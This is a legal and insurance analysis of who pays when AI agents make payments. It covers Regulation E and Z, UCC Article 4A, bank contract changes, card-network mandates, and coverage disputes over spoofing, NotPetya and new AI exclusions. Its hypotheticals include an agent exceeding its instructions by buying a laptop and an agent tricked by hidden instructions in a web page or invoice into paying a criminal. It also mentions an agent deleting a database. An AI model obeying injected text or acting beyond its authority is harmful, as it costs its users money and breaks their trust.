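The theft is the easiest version. Wipfli's *Regulation E consumer liability* describes a similar case in which a thief makes $900 of charges over five days and the consumer owes $50. She may owe nothing, because the card networks promise "zero liability" for unauthorised charges, with some conditions. The result should be the same if the thief stole the password from the company that runs the agent. In an example from the CFPB, a consumer shares account details with a merchant, and a hacker then breaks into the merchant's computers. The hacker's transfers are unauthorised because the consumer gave access only to the merchant.

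The mistaken laptop purchase is nearly as clear under debit rules, but the result is the opposite. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* says that a transfer is presumed authorised if the consumer gave an agent her credentials to make payments, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. The agent is like the daughter with the debit card. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, adds that the consumer would have to show that she received no benefit, which is difficult if she has a new laptop. Lande, who advises banks, raises a possible exception if somebody fraudulently induced her to give the agent her card details. That might apply if the AI company had lied about its product, but probably not if the product merely performed poorly.

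Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, treats authority even more broadly. A charge is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to think that someone may act for her. A shop that received her card details from her own agent could easily argue that the agent had apparent authority. However, credit card users can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some customers to use this right when they merely dislike what the agent chose, and expects merchants to bear the loss. The woman has a better argument if she refuses the delivery than if she keeps the laptop for a month.

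In Britain the refund scheme would not help her, because nobody defrauded her. Credit card issuers there share a merchant's liability for many purchases over £100, but only if the merchant misled the customer or broke the contract. This shop sent what the agent ordered. Her best remedy is probably the right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days.

The manipulated agent is much harder to classify because at least three familiar descriptions fit it. If the woman gave the company that runs the agent access, and its software then exceeded her instructions, the case resembles the daughter with the debit card and she pays $900. If the agent stands in for her, the criminal has deceived the sender of the money, as in the "safe account" scam, and she again pays $900. But she could also argue that the criminal took over her software. The CFPB treats a payment as unauthorised when a fraudster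 hacks a consumer's phone and uses its mobile wallet, and if her case is treated the same way, she pays at most $50.

The comparison with the hacked phone is most persuasive if the criminal's text named the recipient and the amount. In that case, the agent had no real part in choosing the payment, and the woman never gave the criminal permission to do anything. But the criminal did not obtain her password or break into her device, and a bank could argue that the agent started the transfer. No American court seems to have decided the question.

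The word "person" causes part of the difficulty. The test in Regulation E is whether a person other than the consumer started the transfer, and it defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software. The company that runs the agent is an organisation, so a bank can say that the consumer gave that company access. This is less convincing if the agent runs on her own computer, as Perplexity's shopping assistant did when the Ninth Circuit called it the user's tool. If the agent is only her tool, the unwanted laptop is her own purchase. But calling the agent a tool helps her when a web page manipulates it, because a criminal who takes over somebody's tool looks like a hacker. A consumer's lawyer would therefore be unwise to argue that the agent is or isn't her tool before knowing how the loss happened.

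The British scheme has a similar gap. A bank could argue that the criminal deceived software and not a consumer. The better reading is that he deceived the customer through her agent, since the scheme exists to protect people from this kind of theft, but it was written with people who make their own payments in mind. The scheme would not apply if the agent paid by card. The bank might also argue that the customer was grossly negligent in giving her password to an agent.

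### A $40,000 company payment

The manufacturer whose agent paid a false $40,000 invoice has no rights under Regulation E, because its account is not for household purposes. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law, governs the payment instead. Every state has adopted Article 4A in nearly the same form.

Under Article 4A, a bank and its customer can agree in advance on a security procedure, such as a password and a code from a separate device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by a payment order it never authorised. The customer is not bound if it proves that the criminal did not get in through a person it trusted with payments, through its own systems or through information it controlled.

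The three versions of the $900 loss come out much the same here. A thief with the company's password would pass the bank's checks, and the manufacturer would have to prove that he got it from somewhere else. The agent passes them too, whether it has followed a stranger's hidden instructions or misread an ordinary bill. It also had authority to pay bills, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to call the payment unauthorised. The company will probably bear the $40,000 in all three versions unless it can recover the money from the criminal, the agent's supplier or an insurer. (Crime policies have their own rules about tricked payments.)

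Lawsuits under Article 4A therefore tend to be about the security procedure. In 2010 criminals used stolen credentials to send $440,000 from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that handled money for property sales. Its bank, BancorpSouth, had offered a system in which one employee entered a payment and another approved it, but Choice Escrow had declined. A federal appeals court ruled for the bank in 2014. Two years earlier, another appeals court had ruled against the bank of Patco, a Maine construction company from which thieves took about $589,000. The bank had asked Patco's employees security questions so often that malicious software could easily record the answers, and its staff had not acted when its system rated the payments very risky.

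A manufacturer that declines two-person approval so that its agent can pay bills alone would be in much the same position as Choice Escrow. If it accepts two-person approval but the bank releases the money on the agent's approval alone, the bank has not followed the procedure and is much more likely to bear the loss. In Britain, the refund scheme might return the whole sum to a company with nine employees but would return nothing to one with ten.

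### Is the law settled?

In June 2026, Goodwin described the division of losses between customers and their banks as "largely settled". On its reading, a customer who gives her login details to another person or to an AI agent bears the losses, unless she had already told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The firm thinks the real uncertainty is between the customer and the agent's supplier. In its example, an agent books a flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and check the bags in again. The customer can say that she obviously wanted a journey she could complete, and the supplier can say that she never said so.

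In *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, a March 2026 article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Clemens reads the law similarly but objects to the result. Clemens imagines an agent that orders the wrong quantity, or pays an absurdly high price that a shop listed by mistake and a human would have noticed. Consumers would lose the dispute rights they have for other electronic payments, whoever made the mistake. Clemens wants the CFPB to state that people who use an agent do not give up all of those rights. The article calls shopping by agent "a genuinely new transaction model" but says most of its risks, such as fraud, are not new to digital payments.

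Goodwin is convincing about business payments and agents that misread a request, but less convincing about manipulated agents and stolen credentials, where the CFPB's examples of a hacked phone and a hacked merchant support the opposite conclusion. Other lawyers are less certain than Goodwin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied the ordinary law of agency to autonomous AI systems. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect AI agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

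Clemens's proposal has a weakness too. If banks had to refund every purchase that an agent got wrong, they would pay for mistakes by software they did not build, on instructions they never saw. It would be fairer if the bank could then recover the money from the agent's supplier, as British banks recover half of a refund from the receiving bank. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a related suggestion by an enforcement lawyer from New York, who said at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Providers are also best placed to reduce such mistakes.

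Banks have told Congress that important questions are open. At a hearing recorded in Rep. Bill Foster's *Bank Policy Institute* (2026), Paige Pidano Paridon, representing the trade group of that name, asked what happens if an agent makes a payment it was not authorised to make, and "who is a consumer in that situation". If the agent's supplier were in some sense the bank's customer, the bank might owe its duties to the supplier. Even if the human is the only customer, the bank still has to decide whose instructions it is receiving.

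### How banks have responded

Several large banks moved to restrict AI agents before this question was settled. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that by October Citi did not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. JPMorgan Chase said it would block them too. Bank of America was limiting access while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that an AI authorises, and it wanted a human to approve money leaving an account. The banks had also told regulators that agents might move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would benefit customers at the banks' expense.

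Banks began to change their contracts in November. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reported that major American banks were making customers fully liable for incorrect transfers by AI assistants. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), which took effect on 24 November, says that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Citi's new terms go further, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). They treat everything an agent does as the customer's own act and make the customer responsible even if somebody hacks the agent. PNC and Citizens made similar changes.

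The Wells Fargo wording concerns the first condition in Regulation E. If the agent's request came from the customer, then nobody else started the transfer, and it cannot be unauthorised. But the Act does not let banks use a contract to limit customers' rights further than the law does. Under CFPB guidance, a consumer may have given a third party actual authority, but an agreement cannot restrict her rights beyond that. The new terms may therefore do little more than restate existing law when an agent buys the wrong laptop. Their validity is much more doubtful when a hacker steals a password from the agent's supplier. Citi's rule for hacked agents seems hard to reconcile with the CFPB's example of the hacked merchant, at least for consumer accounts. Even an unenforceable term can save a bank money, though, because a customer who reads it may not ask for a refund.

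### Card network rules and proof of authority

Visa and Mastercard have tried to improve the evidence of what customers authorised. In an ordinary card dispute, the bank that issued the card refunds the customer and can then pass the loss to the merchant through a chargeback. The merchant can contest the chargeback by showing that the customer authorised the payment. This is difficult if an agent placed the order, because the merchant may not know what the customer told the agent. According to PYMNTS, the bank may also see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

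Goodwin explains that Visa requires a company offering payments by agent to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match the permission she gave, and keep records of each transaction. Visa also has a system for giving agents digital credentials that banks can check. Mastercard's "agent tokens" link a particular agent to a consumer's account and the limits she set. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes, records the customer's instructions, such as a price limit, in a signed Intent Mandate. A second record, the Cart Mandate, confirms the particular purchase if the customer approved it or the agent stayed within the limits.

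Such records would settle many arguments about misread requests. If the woman's mandate allowed the agent to compare laptops but not to buy one, she could prove it, and the supplier would struggle to blame her. The records would help less if a criminal manipulated the agent, because it might still hold genuine credentials and spend within its limits on goods that only the criminal wanted. Goodwin notes that a supplier that follows the network's rules can probably avoid its fines, but customers can still bring claims that the agent exceeded its authority.

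The records also create a new kind of consumer mistake. A customer who sets a broad limit because the menu is tedious has signed a record that can be used as evidence against her. Goodwin recommends asking the customer to confirm when an amount or merchant is unusual, and concedes that asking users to approve each merchant's terms would make the product less attractive.

### What regulators have done

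Federal regulators have mostly not addressed these questions. In August 2025, the CFPB asked for comments on who may act as a consumer's "representative", but for a rule about access to financial data, not losses. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, and that state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

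In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining how banks assign liability for agents. California is looking at whether major banks' new contracts unfairly shift losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). A state cannot rewrite Regulation E, but it can challenge a contract term as unfair or misleading. If California does so, the banks may have to defend describing a hacked agent's payment as the customer's own act.

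## Phishing, cyberattacks and AI losses in insurance contracts

A company that cannot get a payment back from its bank may turn to its insurer. Most businesses hold several policies. A crime policy covers theft and fraud, a cyber policy covers computer break-ins and their consequences, and a general liability policy covers claims by other people for injury or damage. The insurer pays only if the loss fits the policy's wording, which often predates the use of AI agents.

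### Is a spoofed email "computer fraud"?

Spoofing means disguising an email so that it appears to come from somebody else, such as a supplier or senior executive requesting a payment. The law firm Covington (2018) noted that people also call these scams "business email compromise", "social engineering" and "fake president" fraud, and that many victims had found their insurers unwilling to pay. The victims' crime policies covered "computer fraud", and three federal appeals courts had to decide whether that included losses caused when a spoofed email deceived an employee.

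Apache, an oil company in Houston, lost its case in 2016. Three years earlier, a caller claiming to work for Petrofac, one of Apache's suppliers, had asked an employee in Scotland to change the bank account Apache used to pay Petrofac. The employee asked for the request on headed paper. A week later, Apache received an email with a letter attached, from an address very similar to Petrofac's. Another employee checked the request by calling the number on the letter, which the criminals had supplied. Apache then sent them about $7 million. It recovered much of the money but lost about $2.4 million, before subtracting a $1 million deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears).

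In *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016), the Fifth Circuit considered a policy that covered losses "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". The judges called the fraudulent email "merely incidental" to a payment that Apache had authorised. They reasoned that Apache paid because it owed Petrofac money, and that a proper check would have exposed the fraud. Because nearly every fraud now involves a computer, they feared that covering this claim would turn a computer fraud clause into general fraud insurance.

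Medidata, a software company that lost $4.8 million to email spoofing, won its case against its insurer in New York. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Finds Commercial Crime Coverage For $4.8M Email Spoofing Loss* explains that its policy covered fraudulent "entry of Data into" a computer system and changes to data there. The insurer argued that this meant hacking, and Medidata conceded that nobody had hacked it. But the criminals' messages contained code that made Medidata's email system display a senior colleague as the sender. In *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company*, decided in July 2018, the Second Circuit held that this was both an entry of data and a change to it, and upheld an award of $5.84 million, including interest.

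A week later another appeals court ruled for American Tooling Center, a Michigan manufacturer. A criminal had intercepted its correspondence with a Chinese supplier, posed as the supplier and repeatedly asked for payment into new accounts. The company sent $834,107.76. Its policy defined computer fraud in almost the same words as Apache's, and its insurer, Travelers, also argued that this meant hacking. In *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety* (2018), Judge Moore replied that Travelers could have written a narrower definition, as other insurers had.

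The courts also disagreed about what makes a loss "direct". In all three frauds, employees had to take further steps between reading the email and sending the money. The Apache judges treated those steps as separate causes. The Medidata judges applied New York law, which generally treats a loss as direct if it has a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm to carry legal responsibility. They found that employees who thought they were obeying an executive did not break the causal link between the fraud and the loss. Moore found that American Tooling's loss was direct even on a stricter test, because the email had prompted everything the employees did and the money was gone once they sent it.

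Travelers had also argued that American Tooling lost nothing at the moment it paid the wrong person, because it owed its supplier the money anyway. Moore answered with an example in which Alex owes Blair five dollars and is about to hand over the note when Casey snatches it. Nobody would deny that Alex has lost five dollars to Casey.

Her reasoning is more convincing than the Apache decision. Apache did owe Petrofac money, but the loss happened because the email determined where the money went. The Apache judges were right that the clause would cover a great many frauds, but the insurer had chosen the words "any computer". According to The D&O Diary (2018), a blog about corporate insurance, Moore's decision may help policyholders more than the Medidata decision because it depends less on how the criminal manipulated the email system. The Apache decision is formally not a precedent, but the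 three cases together gave companies little confidence that their insurers would pay.

### A separate label with a lower limit

Dickinson Law's *Cyberinsurance Covers Claim, But Probably Not for Long* (2018) predicted that insurers would respond to these defeats by rewriting their policies. Many had already started. An article on Mondaq, a site that collects law firms' commentary, describes the "widespread introduction" of social engineering endorsements before the Apache ruling. These endorsements, which are additions that change a standard policy, expressly cover payments made by a deceived employee, but often with a limit of $250,000 or less, even if the same policy covers computer fraud for millions.

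How a loss is classified can determine how much the insurer pays. Mississippi Silicon, a metal producer, lost about $1 million in 2017 after criminals impersonated a supplier by email. Its policy covered up to $1 million for computer transfer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering fraud. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit held that the company could recover only $100,000, because computer transfer fraud had to happen without the company's knowledge or consent and its own employees had approved the payments.

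In the case of the false $40,000 invoice, the hidden instructions deceived a program, not an employee. The payment could count as computer fraud even on a narrow reading, because a stranger's text entered the manufacturer's system and made it send money without any employee knowing. For the same reason, the insurer might refuse to pay under a social engineering endorsement that requires a deceived employee. A manufacturer could therefore have better cover when its agent is deceived than when its clerk is.

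The insurer's best reply would be that the manufacturer had authorised the agent to pay bills. Another federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2016. Pestmaster, a pest control company, had allowed a payroll contractor to take money from its account for taxes, and the contractor kept it. The judges held that this was not computer fraud because Pestmaster had authorised the transfers. The manufacturer loses if a court thinks of the agent as a dishonest contractor, but probably wins if the court thinks of it as a machine that a criminal has manipulated. If there is no criminal and the agent just misreads a genuine bill, neither kind of fraud cover applies.

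### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In the email cases, insurers argued that a loss did not fit the name of the cover. An insurer can also accept that a loss fits the cover but refuse the claim under an exclusion, a clause that says which causes are not covered. The largest dispute of this kind concerned NotPetya, a malicious program that spread around the world on 27 June 2017.

Attackers broke into the Ukrainian maker of M.E.Doc, accounting software that many companies used to send tax data to Ukraine's government, and hid the NotPetya malware in an update. Merck, an American drug company, received it through a server in its Ukrainian office. The malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within ninety seconds and eventually more than 40,000, interrupting research, manufacturing and sales. It displayed a ransom demand, and some victims paid. The law firm McGuireWoods (2024) puts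 Merck's losses at more than $1.4 billion.

Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover physical loss from any cause they do not exclude. The policies expressly covered the corruption of data and software, but excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its military forces or its agents. The insurers' consultants concluded that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack. By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were still disputing $699 million.

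In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the insurers read "hostile" to include any government act that showed ill will. The New Jersey Appellate Division rejected this reading. Courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in the customer's favour, so the insurers could not rely on the widest dictionary meaning of a word. The judges found that the exclusion required military action and that an attack on a supplier of accounting software did not qualify, whoever was behind it, so they did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible.

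They also reviewed earlier cases. One court had applied a similar exclusion to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down when a flare drifted over from a military operation. Another had refused to apply one when hijackers blew up an airliner in 1970. In each case, the link to fighting mattered more than the violence of the act. The trial judge had reasoned more simply in 2021 that insurers knew governments were carrying out cyberattacks, yet had kept using nearly the same clause for many years. Merck could therefore reasonably assume that the clause still meant traditional war.

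The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, days before oral argument. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential. The appeal ruling stands, but the judges expressly declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

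### From silent cyber to explicit wording

Insurers had a wider problem than the word "hostile", because many property and liability policies neither included nor excluded cyberattacks. An insurer could therefore owe enormous sums for a risk it had never priced, a problem the industry called "silent cyber". Lloyd's, the London insurance market, acted on it well before the New Jersey courts ruled. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) required Lloyd's underwriters to either affirm or exclude cyber cover in every policy. The rule applied to property policies from January 2020, then to liability policies and reinsurance, and the last phase came in July 2021 (Lloyd's, 2022).

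Dunn defined cyber losses to include those from accidental acts and omissions as well as attacks. Losses from an AI agent deleting a database by mistake, as happened at PocketOS, would probably count. This avoids an argument about whether a failure without an attacker is "cyber". But the rule requires only clarity, so an insurer can comply by excluding all cyber losses.

Lloyd's dealt with war separately. From March 2023, it required most standalone cyber policies to exclude certain attacks by states. Customers can still buy cover for those attacks from an insurer willing to sell it, and Lloyd's has a separate code for policies that expressly cover cyber war.

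### Silent AI and the first exclusions

Until recently, most insurance for AI failures was "silent AI", which is possible cover for an AI-related loss under a policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* explains that a cyber policy might pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology errors and omissions policy (insurance against claims that a product or service was faulty) might pay for a software failure.

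Insurers began to end this arrangement in 2025. The most widely available change comes from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard forms that insurers across the United States use. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add its generative AI exclusions to general liability policies. The exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury (such as defamation) that arises out of generative AI, so the owner of a chatbot that defames somebody could be left without cover. They would not affect the manufacturer's $40,000 loss, because general liability insurance does not cover a company's own stolen money.

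In late 2025 W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went further than Verisk, whose exclusions concern generative AI and particular injuries. Berkley's exclusion, which brokers call "absolute", removes cover for any use, deployment or development of AI from several kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' insurance, which protects managers against claims over how they ran a company. Suppose shareholders sue the manufacturer's directors for letting payments go out without a second signature. The insurer might well pay for the directors' defence against this complaint if a clerk sent the money, but Berkley's exclusion could leave them to pay for it themselves if an AI agent did.

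Under exclusions like these, a company can be left to pay for an AI failure itself if the failure is classified as a new kind of threat. Otherwise, the company can describe the failure as negligence, a data breach or a theft, and look for a policy that covers that kind of loss. The exclusions therefore give the insurer a reason to stress the role of AI. A company that has bought a policy written for AI also has a reason to stress it.

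Insurance policies for AI failures have multiplied, but they cover different things. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has backed the model performance guarantees that AI developers give their customers. Armilla launched a liability policy for AI errors in April 2025, with support from insurers at Lloyd's, and raised the policy's limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC, a start-up, offers up to $50 million for failures of AI agents and ties the cover to an audit.

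These products have not fully replaced the cover that companies are losing. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force in August, and that no "admitted" product replaced the cover. Admitted insurers are licensed by a state, and their customers usually have some protection if the insurer fails. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) had described the trend a month earlier. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally argues that many companies have lost AI cover without realising it. She has an interest in the problem because she sells risk evidence to underwriters. But Fenwick also warns that insurers can narrow cover by changing a definition, which customers may not notice until they make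 a claim.

Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding wording that expressly covers AI, while American insurers still focus on exclusions. Fenwick considers cyber policies the most stable source of cover for now, because many insurers treat AI as another way to commit familiar offences such as unauthorised access and fraud.

### How courts might read an AI exclusion

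No court appears to have ruled on any of the new exclusions. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), an article in the December issue of an insurance magazine, still refers in its title to "the Coming Coverage Fights". Most of these disputes are likely to concern the phrase "arising out of". If an employee asks a chatbot to improve the wording of a safety notice and someone is injured because the notice is wrong, the injury arises out of generative AI in some sense, but the error might have been in the employee's draft.

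Both sides can draw on the older cases. Courts in Michigan and New Jersey read exclusions against the insurer that wrote them, which would favour the injured company if AI played only a minor role. But they also enforce clear exclusions, and the judges in Merck's case cited several rulings that had applied broadly worded ones, including an exclusion for claims "arising out of" employment. Insurers who have just written a clause about AI are in a much better position than Merck's insurers, who relied on a clause from the 1950s.

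The new clauses could also help customers whose policies lack them. Moore held it against Travelers that other insurers had defined computer fraud more narrowly. A company whose 2026 policy does not mention AI could likewise point out that its insurer did not use a ready-made exclusion that was available. The insurer might answer that the exclusion only clarifies what the policy already meant, but courts have not been very receptive to that kind of argument.

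When somebody sues a company over its AI system, the person suing often classifies the failure before the company or its insurer does. The insurer generally looks at the legal claim rather than the technology, which Fenwick calls "classification risk". If a hiring tool rejects an applicant, a claim of discrimination points to employment insurance, while a claim that the software was defective points to technology insurance. The applicant's lawyer chooses which claim to bring, and has a good reason to prefer one that an insurer will pay.

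### Mapping what insurers claim to cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to find out which insurance products cover AI losses. It compares 55 threats, including prompt injection, deepfake fraud and false statements by a model, with 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products expressly cover AI, six are older types such as cyber and crime insurance, and six are exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently decided whether the product covers the threat, excludes it, is silent or unclear about it, or has no public position on it. They settled disagreements by discussion or, if that failed, chose the more cautious answer.

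No relevant position was found for most combinations of insurance product and threat. Among the other 461, the product covered the threat in 52.7%, did not address it in 27.5% and excluded it in 19.7%. The market for AI cover was therefore growing while other insurers withdrew.

These figures reflect insurers' public statements, not the claims they pay. If a product page mentions "hallucination", the study counts that as cover, even though the contract may exclude it. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit. They recorded Berkley's exclusions as applying to 39 threats and Verisk's to only three, because those three were the only ones that Verisk's public wording clearly excluded. Verisk's exclusions would apply to considerably more threats if a court read "arising out of" broadly.

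The percentages also give every product the same weight. The policy from AIUC, a company that emerged in 2025, accounts for 44 of the 243 combinations with cover. Standard cyber insurance also counts as one product, though thousands of businesses hold it. A typical company is therefore much less likely to have express AI cover than the 52.7% figure suggests.

Insurers also do not concentrate on the losses that occur most often. A companion paper compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model's performance declines as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

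### The shared model

Leung and colleagues looked for AI risks that are new as insurance problems and accepted only one, the dependence of many businesses on the same few models. They also considered agents that combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out, which makes theft by prompt injection possible, but concluded that the first response should be to change the agent's configuration. They did not count companies that lie about their use of AI as a new problem, because insurers have long refused to cover deliberate deception.

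Insurance works because most customers do not have losses at the same time. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, and their losses are independent, it can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never receive more than 25 claims. If all the losses come from a fault in one shared model, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year out of a hundred. It cannot collect $1 billion in premiums without driving its customers away.

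The claim of novelty is only partly right. NotPetya reached companies in at least 64 countries through one supplier's software update, and Leung and colleagues themselves name the 2020 compromise of SolarWinds, another software supplier, as the closest parallel. Their argument about measurement is stronger. Insurers can share the cost of a hurricane with investors through bonds that pay out when the storm reaches a certain strength. But a model can become worse at one task without any outage, and nobody has agreed on an event that would trigger payment. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to react first by lowering coverage limits or excluding failures at a model's developer.

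### The Arup fraud

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video conference with someone who appeared to be the chief financial officer. Criminals had cloned the officer's face and voice with AI, and the employee sent them about $25 million. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, later called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said that nobody had compromised the firm's systems.

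That description may be accurate, but it could limit how much a company with ordinary insurance recovers. Cyber policies commonly require unauthorised access to a computer system, which did not happen here. Under the crime policy, Moore would probably treat the video call as the use of a computer to cause a transfer, while the Apache judges would probably treat it as incidental to a payment that the employee authorised. The social engineering endorsement fits best, but it pays the least, and a limit of $250,000 would return 1% of the money.

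Insurance that names deepfakes may still not cover the stolen money. Coalition, a cyber insurer, announced a deepfake endorsement in December 2025, but Leung and colleagues explain that such an endorsement may cover only the cost of responding to the incident, so recovering the stolen money still depends on the crime policy. They also found it unclear whether an AI-generated message counts as a "direct" communication under crime policies. If the crime insurer had added a broad AI exclusion, the company could lose even the $250,000.

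Fenwick recommends that companies negotiate their own wording, or set up their own insurance company (a captive) to pay when each outside insurer cites a different exclusion. A firm the size of Arup can do this, but a small manufacturer usually has to accept a standard policy. Its best protection against the same fraud is probably a rule that someone rings the finance director on a known number before sending the money.

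## Harmful products: when an unknown risk excuses the maker

An insurer pays under a liability policy only if its customer owes somebody damages. When a product has hurt someone, whether the customer owes damages usually depends on product liability, the law on when makers and sellers must pay for harm their products cause. Makers have often argued that nobody knew of the danger. Courts have disagreed about whether this excuses them, and a developer whose AI system fails in a new way may well argue the same.

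### From contract to strict liability

Until the early twentieth century, courts mostly treated a maker's duty of care as part of the contract of sale, so a customer who bought from a dealer had no claim against the maker. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown out of the car when a wheel with weak wooden spokes collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it properly. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court held that a company must take care over any product that will foreseeably endanger people if it is badly made, including people who have no contract with the company.

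MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless, which is difficult for someone who has never seen inside the factory. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and California's Supreme Court let the jury infer carelessness from the explosion. Justice Roger Traynor wanted to stop requiring proof of carelessness. He argued that makers are in the best position to reduce such hazards, and that they can insure against the rest and spread the cost through their prices. The court adopted his rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home workshop tool and hit the tool's owner in the forehead. Under this rule, called strict liability, a company must pay for injuries from a defective product even if no one proves it was careless. Most other states soon adopted some version of it.

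Strict liability is easiest to apply to a manufacturing flaw, because a court can compare the weak bottle with a sound one. It is harder when every item is the same and the complaint is that the design was unsafe or that the maker gave no warning. A maker can only warn about dangers it knows of, so courts again had to consider what the maker knew.

### Asbestos and the unknowable danger

*Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), a New Jersey Supreme Court case, covered six lawsuits brought by workers who had handled asbestos or by their surviving relatives. The plaintiffs included pipefitters, power company employees and an electrician's widow. Some of the exposure dated back to the 1930s, and asbestos diseases, such as the cancer mesothelioma, can take decades to appear. The plaintiffs said that asbestos products had carried no warning before the 1960s. The companies replied that,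 until then, doctors had believed only people in asbestos textile mills, who breathed far more dust, were in danger.

A federal judge in Texas had already concluded that the industry could have known of the danger by the mid-1930s. The New Jersey judges assumed, without deciding, that the companies were right about the history of the science, and still refused to let them use that as a defence.

New Jersey courts already treated a maker as though it knew of its product's dangers, whether it did or not. The companies wanted the courts to presume knowledge only of dangers that science could have discovered. Justice Morris Pashman replied that it would be odd to make a company pay for a hazard that only a genius could have found but not for an equally serious one that nobody could have found, since it was no more to blame for the first. He thought blame was irrelevant because strict liability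 concerns the product's safety, not the maker's conduct.

The companies also argued that they could not include the cost of unpredictable injuries in their prices. Pashman saw some truth in this, but preferred to spread the cost among everyone who makes and buys products rather than leave it with the sick. He added that industry partly determines what is known about hazards, because they stay undiscovered longer if companies spend little on safety research. He also doubted that a jury could decide what a scientist might have discovered in a particular year, with experts on each side speculating about the history of technology.

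The argument about research is the most persuasive, and it applies well to AI because developers run many of the tests that reveal how their models fail. The argument about spreading costs is weaker because a company cannot raise the price of insulation it sold in 1940. Johns-Manville, facing more than 16,000 lawsuits, filed for bankruptcy seven weeks after the ruling.

Letters from 1935 also gave good reason to doubt that the danger had been unknowable. In them, executives at Johns-Manville and Raybestos-Manhattan, another defendant, had agreed that the less publicity asbestos received, the better. A teaching note, the LSU Law Center's *Guide to Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, calls *Beshada* an extreme case and a reaction to a cover-up.

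### The drug that stained teeth

Two years later, the same court heard a case about a milder injury. Carol Ann Feldman, born in February 1960, had grey teeth because her father, a doctor, had treated her childhood infections with an antibiotic. He said he had given her Declomycin at least seven times between 1960 and the end of 1963. Lederle Laboratories had sold the drug since 1959 but first warned that it could discolour children's teeth in December 1963. The company argued that the side effect had been unknown when it distributed its earlier literature, and a jury found in its favour.

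In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a new trial but retreated from *Beshada*. It held that a maker must warn of dangers it knew about or could have discovered from information reasonably available at the time. The court rejected a duty to warn of anything else, since "a warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing." It limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it.

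The new rule still favoured the injured person in several ways. The maker has to prove that the information was unavailable, because it usually knows the field better than its customers. It must keep up with the science as an expert would. Complaints from enough doctors or consumers can also count as information. A maker that learns of a danger after the sale may also have to tell existing customers.

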